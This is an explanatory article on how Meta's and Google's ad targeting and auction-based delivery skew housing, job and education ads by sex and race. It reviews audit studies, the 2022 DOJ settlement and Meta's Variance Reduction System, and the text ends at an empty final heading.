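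The researchers also tried an ordinary use of the tool, in which an employer looks for people similar to its current staff. They took Facebook as the employer and generated every address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", about 12.4 million in all, of which 11,000 matched users. Men made up 88% of the people shown a job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers, and men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. An employer could get this result without wanting to exclude women, and might even have chosen the tool to avoid excluding them.

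Sapiezynski and colleagues questioned Facebook's view of who was responsible, though they did not accuse the company of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly. Facebook had long held that advertisers, not the company, must comply with civil rights law (The Markup, 2021). That argument is stronger when an advertiser ticks a menu option than when it uploads a sample for a lookalike audience and Facebook picks the millions of people who resemble that sample.

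### What Meta and Google allow now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, withdrew Special Ad Audiences after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars advertisers from using any lookalike audiences for housing, job or financial ads in the United States, Canada or Europe. Meta extended the restrictions to Europe in December 2021, two years after the United States, and its *Discriminatory Practices* says they apply only in "certain parts" of the continent.

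Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* sets narrower limits for housing, job and consumer finance ads. Google introduced them in October 2020, and they apply only in the United States and Canada.

| | Meta, United States | Meta, Europe | Google, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Fixed at 18 to 65+ | Same, but credit advertisers may choose a range to meet local or industry rules | No selection by age |
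| Gender | All genders | All genders | No selection by gender |
| Smallest radius | 15 miles (or 25 km) | 15 km | 1 km |
| Postcodes | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Interests | Approved list, inclusion only | Approved list, inclusion only | Google's ready-made audiences |

In the United States, Google also bars advertisers from selecting audiences by marital or parental status. In Europe it has no equivalent list for these ads and leaves advertisers responsible for obeying local law.

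A smaller radius makes it easier to select an audience by race. A 15-mile circle around a point in Brooklyn takes in most of New York City, while a 1 km circle can fit inside one neighbourhood. A landlord advertising on Google could therefore nearly repeat ProPublica's ZIP code test with several small circles. On Meta, the main remaining tool is the uploaded list. Advertisers can check whether a customer list is eligible for a housing, job or financial campaign, but Meta's developer rules do not include the eligibility criteria.

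## How ad auctions deliver the same ad to different groups

After an advertiser selects an audience, the platform decides which people in it see the ad. This step, called ad delivery, can give men and women, or black and white users, very different chances of seeing an ad that the advertiser aimed at all of them.

Each time a platform such as Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads whose selected audience includes that person. The ad with the highest total value wins. In their 2025 evaluation of Meta, Imana and colleagues give the formula as:

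total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given person is to produce that result. The quality score is the platform's estimate of how good the ad's image and text are. Most advertisers set only a budget and a goal, and Meta's software chooses a bid for each person. The advertiser does not see the bids, predictions or scores.

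### Two auctions that reach only men

Suppose an employer bids $5 per click for a job ad aimed at both men and women. For simplicity, the quality score is zero and the ad faces one rival. In the first example, the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, and the rival ad is worth $0.08 for everyone. In the second, the predicted click rate is 1.5% for both sexes, but the rival pays more to reach women.

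| Example | Viewer | Value of the job ad | Value of the rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | Man | $5 × 2% = $0.10 | $0.08 | Job ad |
| Different predictions | Woman | $5 × 1% = $0.05 | $0.08 | Rival |
| Different competition | Man | $5 × 1.5% = $0.075 | $0.06 | Job ad |
| Different competition | Woman | $5 × 1.5% = $0.075 | $0.09 | Rival |

The job ad reaches every man and no woman in both cases. The first example could have the same outcome even if the predicted click rates were close. At rates of 1.7% for men and 1.5% for women, the ad would be worth $0.085 for men and $0.075 for women, and still only men would see it.

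Real auctions have many rivals, which makes the result less extreme. If the best rival's value varied evenly between $0 and $0.20, the ad in the first example would win half of its auctions for men and a quarter of its auctions for women. If equal numbers of men and women were online, men would receive two-thirds of its impressions, even if the platform had no record of anyone's sex.

An outsider who sees only the final audience cannot tell the two examples apart. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs, including ads for an executive coaching service. The coaching service might have aimed its ads at men, rivals might have paid more for women, or Google might have predicted fewer clicks from women. "We cannot determine who caused these findings," they wrote, in a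 passage quoted by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*

### Evidence on competition

To look for the cause, Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They aimed it at all adults in 191 countries, with the same maximum bid for both sexes. The maximum started at $0.20 per click, and they raised it to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people. Facebook showed the ad about 4.5 million times, 56% of them to men. Men aged 18 to 24 received 15% more impressions than women of that age, and men aged 35 to 44 received 45% more.

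A lack of interest among women did not seem to explain why the ad reached fewer of them. Women clicked on 0.167% of the impressions they received, and men on 0.131%. Women were also more active on Facebook than men, so they were not harder to find. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was no larger in countries where women had less schooling or were less likely to work. A larger gap in those countries would have suggested that Facebook's system had learned from local prejudice.

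The remaining explanation was that women were more expensive to advertise to. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with a larger difference at ages 25 to 44. Other advertisers had a reason to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker examined one online retailer's records and found that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping cart.

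The STEM advertiser paid about the same per click for men and women, roughly 12 cents. Showing ads to women could still have been more expensive, because an advertiser with a capped bid loses the expensive auctions and pays nothing for them. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the auctions, and they call their evidence on competition suggestive.

Competition could also explain part of the difference in click rates. In the second example above, suppose predicted click rates vary from person to person. The job ad then wins the auctions for men whose predicted rate is above 1.2% and women whose rate is above 1.8%. The women who see it will click more often than the men, even if the two sexes are equally interested on average. The higher click rate among women therefore doesn't show that women in general were more interested in the ad.

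Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms:

| Platform | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 191 countries | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 0.131% | 0.167% |
| Google display ads | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not reported | Not reported |

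Men received more impressions on every platform, but the cause may have differed. On Instagram, men clicked more often, and a click cost $0.95 from a man and $1.74 from a woman, so click predictions and competition between advertisers could both have led to more impressions for men. On Google, the advertiser had to choose keywords such as "engineering careers", which may have made the audience more male before any auction took place.

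An advertiser might try to correct the imbalance by bidding more in a separate campaign for women. But when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules did not allow job ads to exclude either sex.

If women cost more to reach than men, they should make up a larger share of the people an ad reaches as its budget grows. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* by running one ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest, which is close to their 46% share of Facebook's US users.

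This experiment showed that budget alone can change who sees an ad, but it did not isolate the effect of competition, because a higher bid can also win auctions for people whom the platform expects to click less. In the first example, the employer would start to reach women by bidding more than $8, even though the rival pays the same for both sexes.

### Evidence on predicted relevance

To test the platform's predictions, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that the ads faced the same competition. More than 75% of the people who saw a bodybuilding ad were men, while more than 90% of those who saw a cosmetics ad were women.

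The researchers then rebuilt the two ads piece by piece. With only a web link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the image brought back most of the skew. The skew also appeared as soon as the ads started running, before many people could have reacted to them. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

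This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself. To check, Ali and colleagues chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. Each copy looked like a white square on a screen, but the file still contained the picture. When the audience was all US users, the pictures aimed at men reached about 60% men and those aimed at women reached about 45% men, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook was almost certainly predicting relevance from the image file.

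The researchers next ran ads for 11 types of job, each with five different images. Since Facebook did not report viewers' race, they inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, they uploaded lists of white voters from one set of media markets and black voters from another. Facebook reported how many people in each market saw the ad, so the researchers counted anyone who saw it in Raleigh as white, for example, and anyone who saw it in Charlotte as black. About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen markets and could not be classified.

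Although all the job ads had the same selected audience, they reached very different people:

| Job advertised | Make-up of the people reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber worker | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% black |

The audiences for housing ads also differed by race, though hardly by sex. Black users made up about 73% of the people who saw ads for luxury rentals and 51% of those who saw ads for cheap houses for sale. The evidence of skew is the difference between ads that ran at the same time, not the luxury rental figure alone, because a generic ad that linked to Google's home page also reached an audience that was more than 70% black. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, switching which markets supplied the black voters and which the white voters, so that local differences in housing demand would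 not look like racial skew.

Competition can still affect two ads differently when they run together, if one appeals more to everyone. Suppose two ads face the rivals in the second example, and the platform predicts a click rate of 3% for one and 1.5% for the other, with no difference between the sexes. The first ad is worth $0.15 and wins the auctions for both sexes, while the second is worth $0.075 and wins only those for men. This could account for a small difference between two ads, but not for one ad reaching 90% men while another reached 85% women, because higher prices for women can only make an audience more male.

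AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, a 2020 investigation in five European countries, found even larger gaps with ads targeted only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and an ad for child care workers to 258 men and 6,456 women. When AlgorithmWatch changed the wording and pictures of a truck-driver ad in France, the audience depended mostly on the picture. The results on Google were weaker and less consistent. The share of women never differed by more than 20 percentage points between ads, and in Germany the truck-driver ad reached the most women. The campaign group Global Witness later ran similar tests of Facebook job ads.

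### Similar jobs at firms with different workforces

Lumber work and child care require different skills, so a platform could argue that it showed each ad to the people most likely to be qualified. US employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications that a job really requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this argument by pairing ads for similar jobs at firms or in industries with different shares of women.

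| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery stores |

A person qualified to deliver pizza is usually qualified to deliver groceries, so if Facebook showed the Domino's job ad to more men than it showed the Instacart job ad, qualifications would not explain the difference.

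The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, using company logos or neutral pictures. They repeated each test with three audiences drawn from North Carolina voters, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and asked the platforms to find people likely to respond. Every ad received at least 340 impressions, and many received several thousand. Facebook reported the viewers' sex directly. LinkedIn did not, so the researchers uploaded lists of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, then inferred viewers' sex from their county.

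They compared the share of women who saw the first ad, s₁, with the share who saw the second, s₂:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s is the share of women across both ads, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences. If the true shares were equal, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. For example, Domino's ads reached relatively more men than Instacart ads, and Netflix ads reached relatively more women than Nvidia ads. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, with a Z of 2.15, and it skewed in the opposite direction from the existing workforce. If there were no skew, nine independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

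The LinkedIn tests are evidence against a large, consistent skew on the platform, but they could have missed a modest one. In one run, women accounted for 49% of the 474 classifiable impressions of the Domino's ad and 54% of the 426 for Instacart. With a Z of about 1.6, that gap was not significant; it would have had to be about 6.5 points. In the same audience, the gap for engineers was close to zero, and the gap for sales jobs was six points in the opposite direction. LinkedIn also withheld the location of 31% to 44% of impressions in these tests.

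Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook tests with the ads set to reach as many people as possible, rather than people likely to respond. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explained only part of the skew.

### Similar courses at different kinds of college

The same approach can test for racial skew. In 2022, 25% of students at US for-profit colleges were black, compared with 14% at public colleges. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. All six colleges offered online, part-time degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants.

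The researchers ran the ads on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024. Each audience contained 15,000 black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters, and each ad reached at least 1,500 people. As in the housing tests, they inferred race from media markets, then repeated each comparison with the markets switched. The first set of ads used the same headline for every college, with a picture of the campus or a logo.

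In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of black users than the public college's ad. Five of the differences were statistically significant, even after a correction for multiple tests. In one run of the Strayer and Colorado State pair, the difference was 7 percentage points.

Advertisers rarely use such neutral pictures. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues had already found in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022) that the faces in an ad influence who sees it. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated their own test with ads that the colleges had used. The for-profit colleges more often showed black people in their ads and the public colleges more often showed white people, so the researchers chose pictures that matched this pattern. The skew grew for all three pairs and was significant in each. One run for Strayer and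 Colorado State produced a difference of 11 points. The colleges' choice of pictures and Meta's predictions both contributed to this larger gap.

The researchers also tested ads for three private colleges whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. In one comparison, black users made up 52% of the people who saw an ad for DeVry University and 44% of those who saw one for Colorado State. Two of the three comparisons showed a significant difference. A lawsuit over Meta's delivery of college ads followed.

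Inferring race from location gives imprecise estimates. In a version that used Florida and North Carolina instead of media markets, the black share of one for-profit college's audience was about 52% in one run and 70% when the researchers switched the states. Comparing two ads run at the same time is more reliable than either figure, because anything that affects both ads equally cancels out. However, the differences in the main tests are small enough that a difference in the colleges' overall appeal could have contributed to them, as in the 3% and 1.5% example.

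### Does the skew reflect users' interests?

A platform can reply that it shows people what they want to see. When Ali and colleagues ran ads for lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music list, 45% for a general list and 13% for the hip-hop list. They accept that, if tastes differ this much, the system may have been working as intended. A similar difference in interest might explain why more men see ads for lumber work.

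The STEM ad is the clearest case against the explanation that women are shown an ad less often because they are less interested in it. Facebook showed the ad to fewer women than men, yet the women who saw it clicked more often. Even allowing for the fact that competition in the auction selects people who are likely to click, those click rates don't suggest that women were less interested.

The image tests are harder to interpret. Facebook could have learned from earlier ads that men and women tend to click on different pictures, and its predictions could have been right on average. But clicking on an attractive picture doesn't necessarily mean that someone is interested in the job. When AlgorithmWatch put a picture of cosmetics on an ad for truck drivers, the audience changed even though the job was the same.

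The paired job ads rule out a difference in qualifications as the cause of the skew, but not a difference in taste. Women might prefer working for Netflix to working for Nvidia, perhaps because Netflix already employs more women. Such a preference would not easily explain the skew that remained when the advertiser asked for maximum reach, since a person's likelihood of clicking should then matter much less. In the college tests, black users might have known more about Strayer or had relatives who studied there. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing non-elite colleges and audiences in a different state from the colleges, but could not eliminate it.

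The platform chose who saw the ads, so none of these studies could directly test users' interests by showing each ad to a random sample of men and women, or of black and white users, and comparing their responses. The studies show that real interests do not explain all of the skew, but not how much of it they explain. They also show that Facebook acted on predictions before users had a chance to respond.

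A woman who wants to drive a truck may therefore never see the ad, in which case she cannot correct the prediction by clicking on it. Piotr Sapiezynski, a researcher on the 2019 study, told AlgorithmWatch that the mechanism was "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat itself.

### Evidence from current systems

Most of this evidence is several years old, and Meta has since introduced a system to correct the delivery of housing, job and credit ads in the United States. Recent research has also turned to correcting skew. *Into the Unknown* (2026), for example, examines how to reduce it when demographic data are missing. Two studies from 2025 still provide evidence about how Meta delivers ads without its correction system.

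For their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran ads for a hair product, golf, two public colleges, insurance and financial services. They measured the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. For race, it was above 10% in all 18 runs without Meta's correction. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's impressions, for example, but made up an estimated 42% of the eligible audience. For sex, the share was below 5% in 15 of 18 runs, even though the researchers had picked the hair and golf ads partly because they expected them to reach men and women unevenly. The makeup of the eligible audience is uncertain because the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of ads that Meta had corrected.

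The other study, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), used Meta's own records of 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers started in spring 2025. Four of the five authors work for Meta. An A/B test randomly divides users into groups and runs a different version of a campaign in each. The groups start out alike, so if different kinds of people see the two versions, the settings or the delivery system must have caused the difference.

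Burtch and colleagues compared the people who saw each version on 86 features, including age, sex and numerical summaries of behaviour that Meta uses to rank ads. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points for a trait that half of users have. In the full sample, 22% of differences exceeded this threshold, though many advertisers had also changed the budget or the selected audience between versions.

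They then looked only at tests in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bid settings. Among tests that aimed for conversions, such as purchases, 14.4% of differences were meaningful, compared with 5.1% for awareness tests. This matches the 2021 finding that a goal of maximum reach reduces skew. In 20 awareness tests with stricter settings, including still images and about one impression per person, they found no evidence of imbalance. Few advertisers use such settings, and finding 17 of the 20 tests required searching two years of records.

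Meta's researchers say these differences are intentional, because advertisers want to know how each version will perform under normal delivery. Their results confirm on a large scale that different ads reach different people even when the advertiser's settings are the same. The researchers did not report a separate figure for sex, and they did not measure race.

The recent evidence is strongest for racial skew, which appeared in the college comparisons of 2023 and 2024 and in the uncorrected ads of the 2025 evaluation. Two of those uncorrected ads were for public colleges from the earlier study, but they were not paired with ads for for-profit colleges. The 2025 studies did not reproduce the very large gender differences that researchers found in job ads from 2019 to 2021. They also did not repeat the tests that used paired job ads, different budgets or transparent images, so those results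 describe Facebook as it worked at the time.

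## Correcting skewed delivery: Meta's Variance Reduction System and its alternatives

In 2023 Meta began adjusting its bids for US housing ads so that the people who see an ad would more closely resemble the audience the advertiser selected. It built the software for this, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to settle a US Justice Department lawsuit.

### The 2022 settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated Facebook on its own initiative and charged it with housing discrimination. Facebook chose to answer the charge in federal court, so HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the suit alleged that Meta let advertisers select housing audiences by protected traits, and that its lookalike tools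 and ad delivery algorithms took those traits into account. The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The parties settled within days, so no court ruled on either claim.

The settlement placed these duties on Meta:

- It had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022.
- By the same date it had to build a system to reduce differences by race, ethnicity and sex between the selected audience and the people who saw a housing ad. If the department found the system inadequate, the agreement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead.
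- It had to give an outside reviewer any information needed to verify compliance.
- It had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

### What the system measures

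Meta calculates two shares for each group, then combines the differences between them:

eligible ratio = the group's share of all ad impressions that the ad's eligible audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days

delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over all groups. This "variance" is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two sets of ratios match, and is unrelated to variance in statistics. If men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women receive 60%, and the eligible ratios are 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would bring it to zero.

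The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose an audience has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 200. The eligible ratio is 60% men, so a housing ad with 60% of its impressions going to men has zero variance.

For race, Meta uses four groups: black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. A small group can receive far less than its share of impressions without raising the variance much. If a group with an eligible ratio of 8% received no impressions, and no other group fell below its own eligible ratio, the variance would be 8%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits, 10%.

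Meta's engineers give two reasons for the choice of baseline in Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Platform rules already restrict how housing advertisers select an audience, and the selection does not depend on Meta's ranking algorithms. The drawback is that VRS preserves any skew in the advertiser's selection. If a landlord uploads a customer list and 80% of the eligible users on it are white, VRS will steer the ad towards an audience that is 80% white.

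### How the system changes bids

VRS repeats four steps while an ad runs:

1. **Count.** Meta collects the ad's impressions in batches. It takes sex from what users have stated and estimates race with BISG, assigning a race when the probability reaches 50%.
2. **Add noise.** Meta adds a random number to each group's count in each batch, to make it harder to work out any one person's race from the totals. Over N batches the noise grows roughly with √N while the count grows with N, so the relative error shrinks as the ad runs.
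3. **Choose a direction.** Each time the ad could appear to someone, one model for sex and another for race decide whether showing it to that person would reduce the variance.
4. **Change the bid.** Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number above or below 1, and the auction then proceeds as usual.

The models in the third step receive data on which groups have had too few impressions so far, along with a numerical summary of the person that Meta built to predict clicks. They do not receive the person's sex or race, and Meta left out of the summary any data that directly contain or derive from protected attributes. The models can favour people from the under-represented groups only if the summary still carries information about sex and race. VRS therefore depends on proxies for these attributes, which also helped to create the skew it is meant to correct.

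Meta trained the models on simulated auctions. If seven of the ten impressions in a batch went to an underserved group and three to an overserved one, the model received a score of 7 − 3 = 4. It received only one score per batch, so it had to learn from many batches which kinds of people raised the score. When the two models disagree, the system does not raise the bid.

The multiplier can reverse the result of an auction. In the earlier example, the job ad was worth $0.05 when shown to a woman and $0.10 when shown to a man, against a rival worth $0.08. Any multiplier above 1.6 would make the job ad win the auction for the woman, and any multiplier below 0.8 would make it lose the auction for the man. Meta uses fixed multipliers rather than calculating one for each auction. It set the upward multiplier high enough to lift a housing ad to first place in about 40% of past auctions, and the downward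 one low enough to push it to last place in about 85%.

Meta tested two versions for two weeks and counted the ads whose variance was above 10%. The version that only raised bids reduced the number of such ads by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Timmaraju and colleagues report only these relative reductions. If 40% of housing ads had been above that threshold for race, for example, a 54% reduction would still have left about 18% above it. Allowing lower bids added 22 percentage points to the reduction for sex and 24 to the reduction for race, but lowering a bid does not by itself show the ad to anyone new.

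### The targets and the reviewer

The agreement sets targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. The reviewer is the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met every target from May to August 2024:

| Trait and limit on variance | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
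|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from Meta's totals for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves, because Guidehouse had no records of individual impressions from the period and, according to Imana and colleagues, runs no test ads and receives no information on costs.

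Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that coverage was sensitive to the 50% cut-off for race. The added noise can also make the results for ads with few impressions look better than they are, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero. Guidehouse considered both practices reasonable and concluded that neither affected its verdict.

Accounts differ on how much the reviewer knows about the noise. Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not give the public or the reviewer the privacy setting that determines how much noise is added. Guidehouse says that the January 2023 agreement defines the noise parameters.

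### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation was the first independent test of VRS on real ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so they used the six non-housing ads described earlier.

Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20, aimed at 30,000 North Carolina voters divided equally among black men, black women, white men and white women. The two copies went to different voters so that they would not bid against each other. Because competition from other advertisers could then differ between the copies, the researchers repeated each test on three pairs of audiences. With six ads and two traits, they made 36 comparisons.

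VRS reduced the variance for race, which had been above 10% in every uncorrected run. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 comparisons and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already small without VRS.

The method favoured this result somewhat, because the researchers estimated the eligible ratios by averaging the corrected ads, which would naturally lie close to their own average. But Meta's estimates of how many voters on each list had accounts implied nearly the same baseline, an audience that was 43% black and 45% male, compared with 42% and 45% from the averages.

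On average, VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Since every ad had the same budget, the two figures largely reflect the same change. This is probably because higher bids win auctions that the ad would otherwise have lost, and those impressions cost more. Meta does not tell advertisers how VRS affected their bids or costs.

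The researchers also found that, in four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain in the other. This was a single ad with a strong initial skew towards black women, so the result shows that VRS can reduce both groups' access, but not how often it does so for housing ads.

Meta had also promised to extend VRS to job and credit ads, as IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* reported. To test the extension, Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad under each category in turn, three times each:

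| How the researchers declared the ad | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Undeclared, no VRS | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit versions stayed above 10%. The settlement sets no targets for these categories and Meta has published none, so Meta could apply a much weaker correction to these ads without breaking any commitment. One ad is weak evidence for a whole category, but all three repetitions gave the same result.

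### What the terms allow

Imana and colleagues also argue that Meta could comply with the settlement without giving more people access to housing ads. They make three criticisms.

**The terms define variance by impressions rather than by reach, the number of people who see an ad.** Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and an ad appears once to each of 500 men. Showing it once to each of 500 women would give a variance of zero. So would showing it ten times to each of 50 women, although ten times as many men as women would have seen it. The researchers recommend calculating variance from reach instead.

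**The target counts every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it gets.** Suppose 81 housing ads have 1,000 impressions each and 19 have a million each. Correcting only the 81 small ads would meet the 81% target for race but cover less than half of one percent of impressions. To estimate the possible effect with real data, the researchers analyzed nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024. Leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of impressions. They assume that housing ads vary similarly in size.

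There is no evidence that Meta has neglected large ads. Guidehouse found slightly higher coverage among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300, which suggests the opposite, though an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for ads of different sizes.

**Meta can reach parity by showing an ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group.** If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women once each, and the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is 0.1. Reducing the number of men to 400 brings the variance to zero without reaching any more women. The terms do not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. The hair product ad provides some experimental support for this criticism, which the first two lack.

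*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that VRS covers only race and sex. The lawsuit also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. VRS also does not address combinations of traits. An ad that reached only 500 black men and 500 white women could have zero variance for both race and sex, even though no black women or white men saw it.

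### Splitting the budget

An alternative is to divide an ad's budget among groups and run a separate campaign for each. Money reserved for women then cannot go to men, even if men are cheaper to reach or more likely to click.

Imana and colleagues compared this method with VRS in another 36 experiments, using the same six ads. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, black men and black women, and a single $20 campaign with VRS for the combined audience. In most comparisons, the split campaigns reached more black users, more white users, more men and more women than VRS did, and at a lower cost per person. Correcting skew therefore doesn't have to reduce reach as much as VRS does.

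Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Each added trait also multiplies the number of campaigns, so covering two sexes and Meta's four racial groups would require eight campaigns.

Most advertisers could not use the method for housing, job or credit ads, because Meta does not let them target those ads by sex or race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser, using its own estimates of race. Meta would then have to sort individual users by estimated race, which VRS avoids doing when it sets a bid.

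### People whose sex the platform does not know

Splitting a budget by sex raises a further problem on Google, which labels users male, female or unknown. A campaign for men and a campaign for women would together miss all the unknown users. Some of these users are non-binary. They are often logged out or have left few traces online, and earlier research links thin online records to low income.

*Into the Unknown* reports a test of a way round this, which researchers ran with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. It had run two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

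Google lets advertisers select users of unknown gender only together with men or women. The researchers therefore alternated two pairs of campaigns over six weeks in early 2025. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men and unknown users. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women and unknown users. Each campaign in a pair received half the budget.

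The table shows men's share of the impressions that went to users with a known label, with 99% confidence intervals:

| Campaign goal | Before the split | Campaigns for one sex only | Campaigns for one sex plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) |
| Conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

The researchers conclude that including unknown users is a useful middle ground between ignoring sex and excluding people. The results support them on cost. Impressions were cheapest before the split, more expensive in the mixed campaigns, and most expensive in the campaigns for one sex only.

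The evidence that the mixed campaigns reduced skew is weak. Men's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points when the goal was clicks, and for both goals the confidence interval after the split includes the original figure. The single-sex campaigns produced a clear change, but for conversions they replaced a small skew towards women with a larger one towards men. The old and new campaigns also ran at different times of year, so other advertisers' behaviour may have affected the comparison.

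Price differences help explain why equal budgets did not produce equal delivery. In the click campaigns that each targeted one sex, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, so showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. To equalize delivery, an advertiser would have to keep adjusting the budget split as prices changed.

Imana and colleagues found budget splitting cheaper than VRS on Meta. The Google study's cost results do not contradict this finding, because that study compared budget splitting with using no correction.

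### The end of court oversight

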